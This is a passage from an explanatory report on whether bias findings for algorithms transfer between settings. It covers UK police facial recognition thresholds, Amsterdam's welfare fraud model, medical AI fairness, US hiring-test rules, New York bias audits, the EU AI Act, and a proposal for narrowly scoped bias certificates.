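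The strictest threshold, 0.90, has its own disparity. The software found the true match for 98% of Asian people, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people. Whether this disadvantages Black people depends on the reason for the search. A missed match benefits a suspect, but it does not benefit a missing person, whom police also use the system to identify.

### Whose photographs come back

The rates above are for the person in the picture that police submit. A false positive puts someone else at risk, because the software returns that person's custody photograph and they may become a suspect. The two people usually, but not always, have the same sex and ethnicity, so the National Physical Laboratory also worked out who would appear as the top false match under different mixes of searches. The table uses a threshold of 0.70, and its first column comes from the arrest numbers the laboratory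 used.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false matches, equal numbers of searches per group | Share of top false matches, searches in proportion to arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Black women's share of the false matches falls from 37% in the balanced test to 9% in the last column. But they are only about 1% of the people searched for in the last column, so their share of the false matches is about nine times their share of the searches, compared with about twice in the balanced test. A police force needs its own search records to work out whom the errors affect, and the algorithm's bias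 still matters once it has them.

### Why the police lowered the threshold again

Jones (2026), a Home Office minister, said in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, that the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported from internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and the council ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

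The documents state that the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex. They also say the share of searches producing a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and that police forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use, so outsiders cannot look up the error rates that apply. The Home Office says that, at the operational setting, the algorithm returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one to find. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. If the Home Office's figure comes from that test, the disparities in police use are probably at least as large, in percentage points, as those in the 0.80 row.

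The higher threshold removed more of investigators' results than one would expect from the test. At 0.90, the software still found 92% of the true matches in the test, but in police use, three quarters of the searches that had produced a potential match no longer did. Some of the lost results must have been false matches, which a higher threshold is supposed to remove. Others were probably true matches that scored low because the image was poor. The volunteers' photographs were in focus and showed open eyes about 200 pixels apart, whereas police often have only a frame of CCTV footage. The laboratory warns that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality.

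The council's figures count potential matches, not correct ones, so they don't show how many useful leads the forces lost. To find out, the police would have to record how many leads at each threshold were correct for each group.

The police also search about a hundred times as many photographs as the laboratory did, which gives every search more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. At any given threshold, false positives should therefore be more common in police use than in the table.

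The Home Office relies on human review to contain the problem. Officers must treat every potential match only as intelligence and look for other evidence before they act. In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know this, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on the results (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, summarising a Guardian report). The inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. As of November 2025, the police chiefs' documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match.

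A product-level test found this problem and identified a setting that would reduce it. The test came late, as forces had been using the updated algorithm since 2021, and Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women and differences between racial groups. But an earlier test would not have been enough, because the police knew the results in 2024 and still chose the lower threshold. Jones (2026) explained in a second answer that one chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing equity against the need to find true matches. The data protection regulator could not examine that choice at the time. It said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before.

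### Another algorithm on the same faces

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the company Idemia for its next national system. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and numbers of searches. The two companies use different scoring scales, so their thresholds are not comparable. A fairer comparison sets each algorithm to produce roughly the same number of false positives overall.

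| Algorithm and threshold | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Idemia, 1860 | 10.0% | 7.8% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 15.6% |

Idemia's false positives are spread much more evenly at both levels, and its differences at the 2% level are not statistically significant. Only the algorithm changed, so this is good evidence for part of the built-in view. A newer version of the same product might also make a difference. The police use version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, and the company told the trade publication Biometric Update that later versions have much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

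Idemia's algorithm also completely separated true matches from false ones. The lowest score for a true match was 3981 and the highest for a false one was 3051, so any threshold in between gave no errors for any group. Disparities reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 95.3% of true matches for Black men but only 90.2% for Black women. Cognitec's strictest setting had produced the opposite pattern (83.0% for Black men and 90.1% for Black women), though that difference was just short of statistical significance.

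A perfect score on 401 people gives limited reassurance, partly because only 60 of them were Black women. If about 5% of Black women had a lookalike in the database close enough to cause an error, a sample of 60 would still include no such women about 5% of the time. Poorer pictures would also lower the scores of true matches, and a larger database would raise the highest scores of false matches, so the gap between them could close.

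The laboratory therefore limits its finding of equitability to a range of thresholds. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* likewise limits its finding of no significant group differences to two stated thresholds. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test commits the department to monitoring the new service in use and allows the police to change its settings later. If investigators again complain about too few leads, the police will again be tempted to lower the threshold, though the resulting disparities should be smaller with this algorithm.

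### A welfare model that changed direction

The city of Amsterdam built, tested and used the Smart Check model itself, so it knew far more about the people the model would affect than a vendor normally could. Caseworkers decide which welfare applications look irregular enough to send to an investigator, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped Smart Check would make this first selection more accurately and with less bias.

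The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, to score each application, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It did not use sex, nationality or age. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists obtained the code and had the city run their tests on its records. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

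The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
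| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure, because its flags were wrong more often for them, and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones deserved investigation, and base rates that differ this much lead to the conflict between calibration and error rates described earlier. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations equally across groups.

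On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, adds that men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city's caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

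The city then reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between wrongdoing and features that were common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups.

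Full-time parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged before the repair, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not checked for. Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs between groups and between measures as unavoidable, and calls those between measures mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility theorems support a weaker claim, since a more accurate model can reduce several gaps together.

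The Municipality of Amsterdam stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023. (The register gives the dates as April to July, and Lighthouse Reports as June to August.) In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation than before, although the aim was to send fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been.

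The extra investigations happened because the cut-off suited the training data but was too low for the public. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the number of people flagged, but it would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

The reversal is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 18 extra people, which could be due to chance. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative difference would just reach statistical significance. The applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those of 2021 and 2022, and the investigators who decided which flags were wrong may have judged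 differently once their decisions had consequences. Smart Check is therefore good evidence that a passing result on a bias test may not hold a year or two later in the same city, but not that a change in population was the sole cause.

The city might have caught the problem with a second trial without consequences, running the reweighted model silently on current applications while caseworkers continued to make the decisions. Experts could have reviewed both sets of flags, along with a sample of applications that neither had flagged. In the live pilot, the model replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applicants.

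The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify piloting an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had found in its own analysis that their selections were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

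### Medical images from another hospital

While the Amsterdam case involved one model in one city, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question across many models and several hospitals in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays, using six datasets from different parts of the world, and ran further tests on images of skin and eyes. They measured fairness as the gap in error rates between groups, such as how often a model missed disease in patients of different races, sexes or ages.

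Earlier researchers had found that medical imaging models can infer a patient's race from an X-ray. A model can use demographic traits as a shortcut. If older patients in the training data more often have a certain disease, for example, the model may predict the disease partly from signs of age. Yang and colleagues found that models did use such shortcuts. They also found that known training methods could remove the shortcuts and close most of the gap between groups with little loss of accuracy, as long as the test images came from the same source as the training images.

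This fairness often disappeared at other hospitals. Models that were more accurate at the original hospital also tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but the fairest models remained the fairest only for some combinations of disease and patient group. The model with the smallest gap in a vendor's test may therefore not be the fairest one at the hospital that buys it.

The models that most often stayed fair elsewhere were those whose internal representations contained the least information about patients' demographics. This helps vendors, who can measure that information before release without knowing who will buy the model. It also supports the tendency view, because a feature of the model helped predict its behaviour in places where nobody had tested it. But the finding is a guide for choosing between models, and a model chosen this way may still have a substantial fairness gap at a particular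 hospital.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff and colleagues (2022) tried to establish why a model that is fair at one site can be unfair at another. They drew causal graphs of how patients, diseases and images are related, then used statistical tests to find out which relationships differed between two sites. Suppose two clinics' images of the same skin condition differ. If the difference disappears when only patients of the same age and sex are compared, the clinics probably differ only in their mix of patients. If it remains, something else differs too, such as the cameras or the way doctors refer patients.

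In both applications, one with skin images and one with health records, the real changes were more complicated than most repair methods assume. Several relationships changed at once, so a method designed for a change in the mix of patients could not be relied on to restore fairness. A hospital can use the tests to detect this problem before it uses a model on patients, but it needs its own data as well as the vendor's.

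### The right prediction for the wrong purpose

A model can also stay accurate in a new place and still treat people unfairly because it predicts the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented the best-known case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. US hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most.

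The researchers examined 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients who scored just high enough to qualify automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

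This happened because about $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on other equally ill patients. Unequal access to care and lower trust in doctors are among the likely causes. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally ill patients had had equal chances of qualifying, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, rather than 17.7%.

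The researchers also trained new models on the same patients and inputs, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions, a difference caused by the choice of target.

An insurer could use the original algorithm to set next year's budget without this problem, because the insurer needs to know costs. The unfairness appears only when someone uses the score to decide who needs care. The algorithm would have passed a bias test comparing predicted with actual costs at every hospital in the country.

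A better test before release could have caught this. It needed only a measure of illness alongside the cost data and a tester who asked how hospitals would use the score. The manufacturer later repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same disparity. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, fell by 84%.

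## What a bias audit or certificate can vouch for

A vendor can offer a buyer several kinds of assurance about bias, and each supports a different conclusion. An *audit* is an examination that produces findings, while a *certificate* is a statement that something met a set criterion. A certificate may cover a product's measured results, its maker's procedures, or a system's fitness for one stated purpose.

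| What the assurance covers | Example | What a buyer may conclude | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured results | A bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 | The tool produced these rates for the people in the data | Whether it would do so for the buyer's applicants and cut-off |
| An organisation's procedures | Certification to the standard ISO/IEC 42001 | The company has a routine for finding and handling risks such as bias | How large the disparities are in any of its products |
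| A system for a stated purpose | The CE mark under the EU's AI Act | The company declares that the system meets the law's requirements for that purpose | Whether the declaration is right, and how the system behaves in other uses |

A company with excellent procedures can still sell a tool that has an impact ratio of 0.6 at some employers. And a ratio of 1.0 for a tool doesn't mean that its maker would notice if the next version did worse.

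### The older argument about employment tests

Psychologists who design employment tests have argued for decades about whether evidence from one workplace applies to another. Their debate is mainly about *validity*, which in hiring usually means how well scores predict job performance. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US professional bodies publish, tie validity to a particular interpretation and use of the scores. The 2014 edition calls it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without naming a use. A test of spatial reasoning may be valid for choosing trainee surveyors but not for choosing receptionists.

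For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists went further and believed that every employer needed its own study. The same kind of test seemed to predict performance well at one firm and badly at another, even when the jobs looked alike. In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that most of this variation was an illusion caused by small samples. When the true correlation between scores and performance is *r*, and a study has *n* workers, chance alone spreads the measured correlations with a standard deviation of about

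(1 − *r*²) / √(*n* − 1)

Suppose the true correlation is 0.25 everywhere and each firm studies 68 workers. Sampling error would give the measured correlations a standard deviation of 0.11, so 95% of firms would measure a correlation between 0.03 and 0.47. Some would conclude that the test was worthless and others that it was excellent, although it worked equally well for all of them. Schmidt and Hunter also allowed for unreliable performance ratings and for firms being able to study only the people they hired. If sampling error and these other distortions together explained at least three quarters of the variation between studies, they treated the test's validity as general. This approach became known as *validity generalization*, and later studies found that the validity of many tests carried over to a wide range of jobs.

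Researchers have since disputed how much of a test's validity carries over between workplaces. Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the usual corrections were too large, and lowered the estimated validity of general cognitive ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31. A correlation of 0.31 is still useful to an employer, but it leaves more room for differences between workplaces.

This research supports something like the built-in view for accuracy, but it doesn't settle the question for bias. A test can have the same correlation with performance at every employer but a different impact ratio at each, because the ratio also depends on who applies and where the employer sets the cut-off. The warning about small samples applies to both accuracy and bias. Suppose a tool would recommend 60% of group A and 54% of group B in the long run at every employer, a ratio of 0.9. With 100 applicants from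 each group, about one employer in six would measure a ratio below 0.8 by chance. An auditor who found that ratios varied between sites would first need to work out how much of the variation was due to chance.

### What the Uniform Guidelines let an employer borrow

Four US federal agencies took a middle position in 1978, when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose test has an adverse impact must normally justify the test with evidence of validity. The employer may use evidence from a test publisher or another employer, but only under strict conditions (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016).

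The borrowed study must clearly show that the test is valid. The employer must show, with an analysis of both jobs, that the people in its job do substantially the same main tasks as the people in the study. The study must also have examined the test's fairness for each race, sex and ethnic group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labour market. Until better evidence becomes available, an employer that cannot run its own fairness study may use a borrowed study that did not examine fairness. No employer may borrow a study if other differences between the two workplaces are likely to affect validity significantly.

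Under the Guidelines, the evidence an employer needs also depends on how it uses the scores. A study good enough to justify a pass mark may not justify ranking applicants if ranking has a greater adverse impact. Studies have no fixed expiry date, but changes in the job or the labour market can make them outdated. An employer cannot rely on a test's reputation, its promotional literature, or the "credentials of sellers, users, or consultants".

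Evidence about adverse impact can also come from other employers. If an employer has too few applicants for a reliable figure, regulators may look at its results over a longer period, or at results from elsewhere if others used the test "in the same manner in similar circumstances". A vendor's pooled figures would meet this condition only if its other customers used the test for similar jobs and used the scores in a similar way.

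These rules give an employer a sensible way to read any vendor's evidence, even though the agencies wrote them for paper tests. The employer starts by assuming that good evidence from one setting can apply in another, then checks for anything that might prevent that. A certificate that names no job, no group of applicants and no method of use would give the employer nothing to compare with its own situation.

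### The Guidelines in 2026

The Guidelines may not last much longer. In the June 2026 opinion that called them unconstitutional, the Office of Legal Counsel objected to the validation rules in particular. It counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study that links test scores to job performance. It also argued that employers should only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that tests are presumptively related to the job. On that reading, few employers would need a validity study, whether their own or a borrowed one.

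OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the change took effect on 31 July and describes its impact on private employers as limited. OPM still requires federal hiring methods to relate to the job and rest on a sound job analysis.

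The employment regulator has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the Guidelines for other employers, for review before any final repeal, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the legal opinion did not amend the federal law against employment discrimination or end claims by private parties or under state law. But Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case about such claims is on its way to the Supreme Court. Employers therefore still have reasons to keep evidence of adverse impact and validity, though federal agencies are less likely to ask for it.

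### What New York City requires an auditor to calculate

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, employers must ensure that an auditor has tested a tool for bias before they use it, and they must notify candidates. The audit must be no more than a year old when employers use the tool, as the department explained in its *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

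If the tool selects candidates or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it produces scores, the auditor calculates each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above the median for everyone in the data. The impact ratio then compares scoring rates instead of selection rates. Auditors do these calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and must report how many people have no recorded race or sex.

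Using the median as the cutoff makes audits easier to compare, but few employers interview half their applicants. In the earlier example of two groups whose average scores differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, about 54% of group A and 46% of group B would score above the median if the groups were the same size. The published ratio would be 0.85, but the ratio would be 0.69 for an employer whose cutoff admitted only the top tenth of group A.

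The law also doesn't set a minimum passing ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although doing so might break others. A buyer who hears that a product "complies with Local Law 144" learns only that someone has calculated and published its ratios. The calculation doesn't involve job performance, so it can't show whether a disparity reflects good or bad predictions.

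### Auditing one employer with another's data

A vendor can commission one audit and offer it to all its customers. The city's rules allow the auditor to pool records from several employers, but an employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if the employer has never used the tool before or gave the auditor records from its own use.

The exception for new users is reasonable because they have no records to give, and they will have some by the time they need another audit a year later. The other condition is weaker than it sounds, because the rules set no minimum for the employer's share of the data. Suppose the tool recommends 60% of group A and 30% of group B in one employer's records, a ratio of 0.5. That employer supplies 1% of the records for each group, and the rates in the other employers' records are 60% and 57%, a ratio of 0.95. The pooled ratio is still 0.95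 to two decimal places. The employer has followed the rule, but the published ratio hides its own result, much as pooling hid the failing positions that Bommasani and colleagues found.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer could not rely on a validity study from a different kind of job, but New York's rules contain no such condition. An audit can combine a tool's records from warehouses and banks. If there are too few records for a statistically meaningful result, the auditor can use test data instead but must explain where it came from.

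The city could fix much of this by requiring auditors to publish each employer's ratio alongside the pooled one, with a margin of error. Small employers' ratios would be imprecise, but readers could at least see that from the margin of error.

### Who publishes audits, and who checks them

Few employers appear to publish the audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and found audit reports for 18. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

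Galdón-Clavell summarises these results by saying that 5% of "covered employers" posted audits and 96% of the audits reported passing ratios. But nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Wright and colleagues named their paper after the difficulty of telling why an employer has published nothing. The employer may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply.

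The 96% figure isn't the share of hiring tools that would pass, either. An employer that receives a bad result can stop using the tool or conclude that the law doesn't cover it, and in either case may never publish the result. Published audits therefore probably look better than unpublished ones.

The city has done little to find out more. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint line, and most never reached the department responsible, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a consultancy that sells help with bias audits. One caller was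 told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found very little wrong with them, but the comptroller found 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it could not show how many others should have done so.

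Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and to check more thoroughly that audits are sound. But it refused to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found. Job applicants rarely know which tool scored them, so a system that depends on their complaints will probably keep missing most problems. The evidence on compliance dates from before these promises, so it cannot show whether they have changed anything.

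### Approval for an intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act ties approval to a purpose rather than to a model. It classes systems for recruiting or selecting people as *high-risk*. Before a company (the "provider") puts such a system on the market, it must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider assesses the system for its *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider has in mind, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

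The purpose determines what the provider has to check. The provider must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must adequately represent the people on whom customers will use the system and, as far as the purpose requires, reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting. A provider that sells a tool for screening warehouse applicants in Spain therefore has a definite population to test it on. A provider that offers to find "talent" anywhere could never fully test that claim, and in principle should need far more evidence.

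The provider of a hiring tool decides for itself whether its evidence is enough. The Act requires an outside body to assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, but a hiring tool needs only an internal check. The provider reviews its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Regulators can later demand the documents and take action if the declaration was wrong. The provider must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system, for example by changing its intended purpose.

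A buyer can conclude from the CE mark that the provider has accepted legal responsibility for claims about a stated use. The mark doesn't establish any particular impact ratio because, as Galdón-Clavell notes, EU law has no equivalent of the four-fifths threshold.

A technical standard is supposed to make the requirements more definite. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one on managing bias, prEN 18283. Once the European Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The bias standard was still a draft at the end of 2025. Until it is final, providers have to decide for themselves which groups to compare, which measures to use and how large a difference is acceptable.

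The delay in the standards also delayed the law. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Galdón-Clavell, citing the Commission, reports that a package agreed in May 2026 extended the deadline to that date. Vendors can assess their hiring tools earlier, but for now buyers in the EU are unlikely to find a CE mark on them.

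### Certifying the company instead of the product

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for an *AI management system*, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and routines for handling AI. An organisation that follows it assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, monitors how well its controls work, and corrects problems. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard and return to check that it still does. The certificate covers only the activities listed in its scope statement, so a buyer should check whether they include the work of the team that makes the product.

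IEEE 7003, a standard published by an engineering association in 2025, deals with bias in particular systems. A developer who follows it works out whom the system will affect, checks whether the data represent them, and sets criteria for evaluating bias. The developer records these decisions in a *bias profile* throughout the system's life and, after release, watches for changes in the data or in the system's surroundings.

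| | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE 7003 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How an organisation manages AI | How a developer handles bias in a system |
| Attention to bias | One of many risks | The whole subject |
| Most useful record for a buyer | The scope statement, and what the auditors found | The bias profile |
| Maximum permitted disparity | None | None |

A buyer cannot learn from either standard how its own applicants will fare. The standards are more useful for judging what will happen when something goes wrong. Amsterdam discovered that the bias in its welfare model had changed direction because it kept measuring outcomes by group during the pilot. Barcelona's employment agency could not find the source of its disparities because it kept no record of searches. A certified management system should make Amsterdam's situation more likely than Barcelona's, although a company can follow every step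 of a routine and still measure the wrong thing.

A buyer would learn more from a vendor's compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 about whether the vendor will still be monitoring the product in two years, and more from its compliance with IEEE 7003 about what it has already checked in that product. IEEE 7003 loses most of this advantage if the vendor won't show the buyer its bias profile.

### One test for everybody or a test at every site

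The case for testing products centrally is strongest for small buyers. Suppose 100 people a year apply to a firm, ten of them from group B, and its tool recommends 60% of applicants from group A and 45% of those from group B. The impact ratio is 0.75, but the firm would need almost ten years of applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then it would probably have replaced the tool. A vendor with enough similar customers could detect the same difference within weeks.

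A central test is cheaper than hundreds of separate ones and lets buyers compare products under the same conditions. It can screen out bad products before they harm anyone, as the National Physical Laboratory's comparison of two face-matching algorithms could have done. That comparison was useful because its task was close to the police's own. Language model benchmarks rarely match the model's actual use that closely.

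Medical researchers have argued the opposite. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Ben Van Calster and colleagues argue that success at some hospitals cannot validate a model for all of them, because patients, measurements and medical practice vary between places and over time. In the same year, Alexey Youssef and colleagues proposed replacing the usual requirement of a study at one or two outside hospitals with *recurring local validation*. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it, then repeat the test at intervals while the model is in use.

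One of the best-known failures of this kind involved a model that US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, had reported a 76% to 83% chance that the model would score a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not. Guessing would give 50%. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues reported a figure of just 63% at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The study found poor accuracy rather than bias, but the hospitals could have discovered the problem only by using their own records.

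Local validation is harder in hiring than in medicine. A hospital usually learns which patients became ill, whatever the model predicted, while an employer sees outcomes only for the people it hired. Small numbers of applicants and missing data on race add to the difficulty.

A buyer does not have to choose between the two kinds of evidence. Statisticians have a standard way of combining a general result with a local one, and Schmidt and Hunter's original method used the same reasoning. Let *T* be the standard deviation of the true disparity between employers, and *S* the standard error of one employer's own measurement. The weight to put on the employer's measurement is

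*T*² / (*T*² + *S*²)

and the rest goes to the average across all employers. Suppose the gap between two groups' selection rates averages 3 percentage points across a vendor's customers, and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 4 points. A new customer with 75 applicants from each group measures a gap of 15 points, with a standard error of about 8. The weight on its own result is 16/(16 + 64), or 0.2, so its best estimate is a gap of 5.4 points. If it had measured the same gap with 750 applicants from each group, the weight would be about 0.7 and the estimate 11.6 points.

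The formula's *T* also measures how much the disparity depends on where the product is used. If *T* were zero, the disparity would be a property of the product, and a customer could ignore its own noisy figures. If *T* were very large, the vendor's average would be almost useless to that customer. A vendor with many customers can estimate *T* after subtracting the variation that chance would produce, but New York's audit rules don't require it to. Publishing *T* next to the average would help buyers more than making the average more precise.

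The method assumes that the new customer resembles the existing ones. A hospital that buys a tool tested only in warehouses should not adjust its own result towards the warehouses' average.

### A certificate with limits

An auditor could certify a product for stated populations, settings and decisions, and list the changes that would void the certificate. The table shows a possible certificate for an imaginary tool that reads job applications.

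| | What the certificate covers | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Version 4.2 with the vendor's standard prompt | The vendor replaces the model, or the employer rewrites the prompt |
| Jobs | Warehouse and delivery work | The employer uses the tool for other jobs |
| Applicants | People in Spain applying in Spanish or Catalan | The employer accepts another language, or its mix of applicants falls outside a stated range |
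| Decision | Recommending 30% to 60% of applicants for interview | The employer recommends a smaller share, or ranks applicants |
| Result | An average impact ratio of 0.90, with true ratios from 0.82 to 0.98 at nine in ten sites | The employer's own ratio is below 0.8 by more than chance would explain |
| Period | Twelve months, using records from the past year | The period ends |

Most of these limits have precedents. The Uniform Guidelines distinguish a pass mark from a ranking, the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and the National Physical Laboratory limited its findings on face matching to particular thresholds. The expiry date is a compromise, because no research establishes how long a bias result stays valid. Barcelona's shortlisting gap shrank gradually over five years, while Amsterdam's disparities reversed within about two.

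Impact ratios can fall as employers become more selective, so an employer that recommends 5% of applicants would need other evidence, even if it met every other condition. The auditor could cover more employers by publishing impact ratios at several cut-offs.

Some of the conditions are hard to check. The vendor may not know that an employer has changed the cut-off, and the employer may not notice that the vendor has replaced the model, so each would have to inform the other. The employer can compare its applicants with the stated range, but to find out whether the scores mean the same thing in its warehouse, it would have to collect its own results, which would be slow.

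Narrow certificates also leave many buyers without a product certified for their use. A vendor would first certify its product for the jobs and countries where it has the most customers, so an employer hiring for a rare job in a small country might never find a product certified for that use. This is inconvenient, but a broad certificate based on the same data would not give the employer any more evidence that the product is fair for that use.

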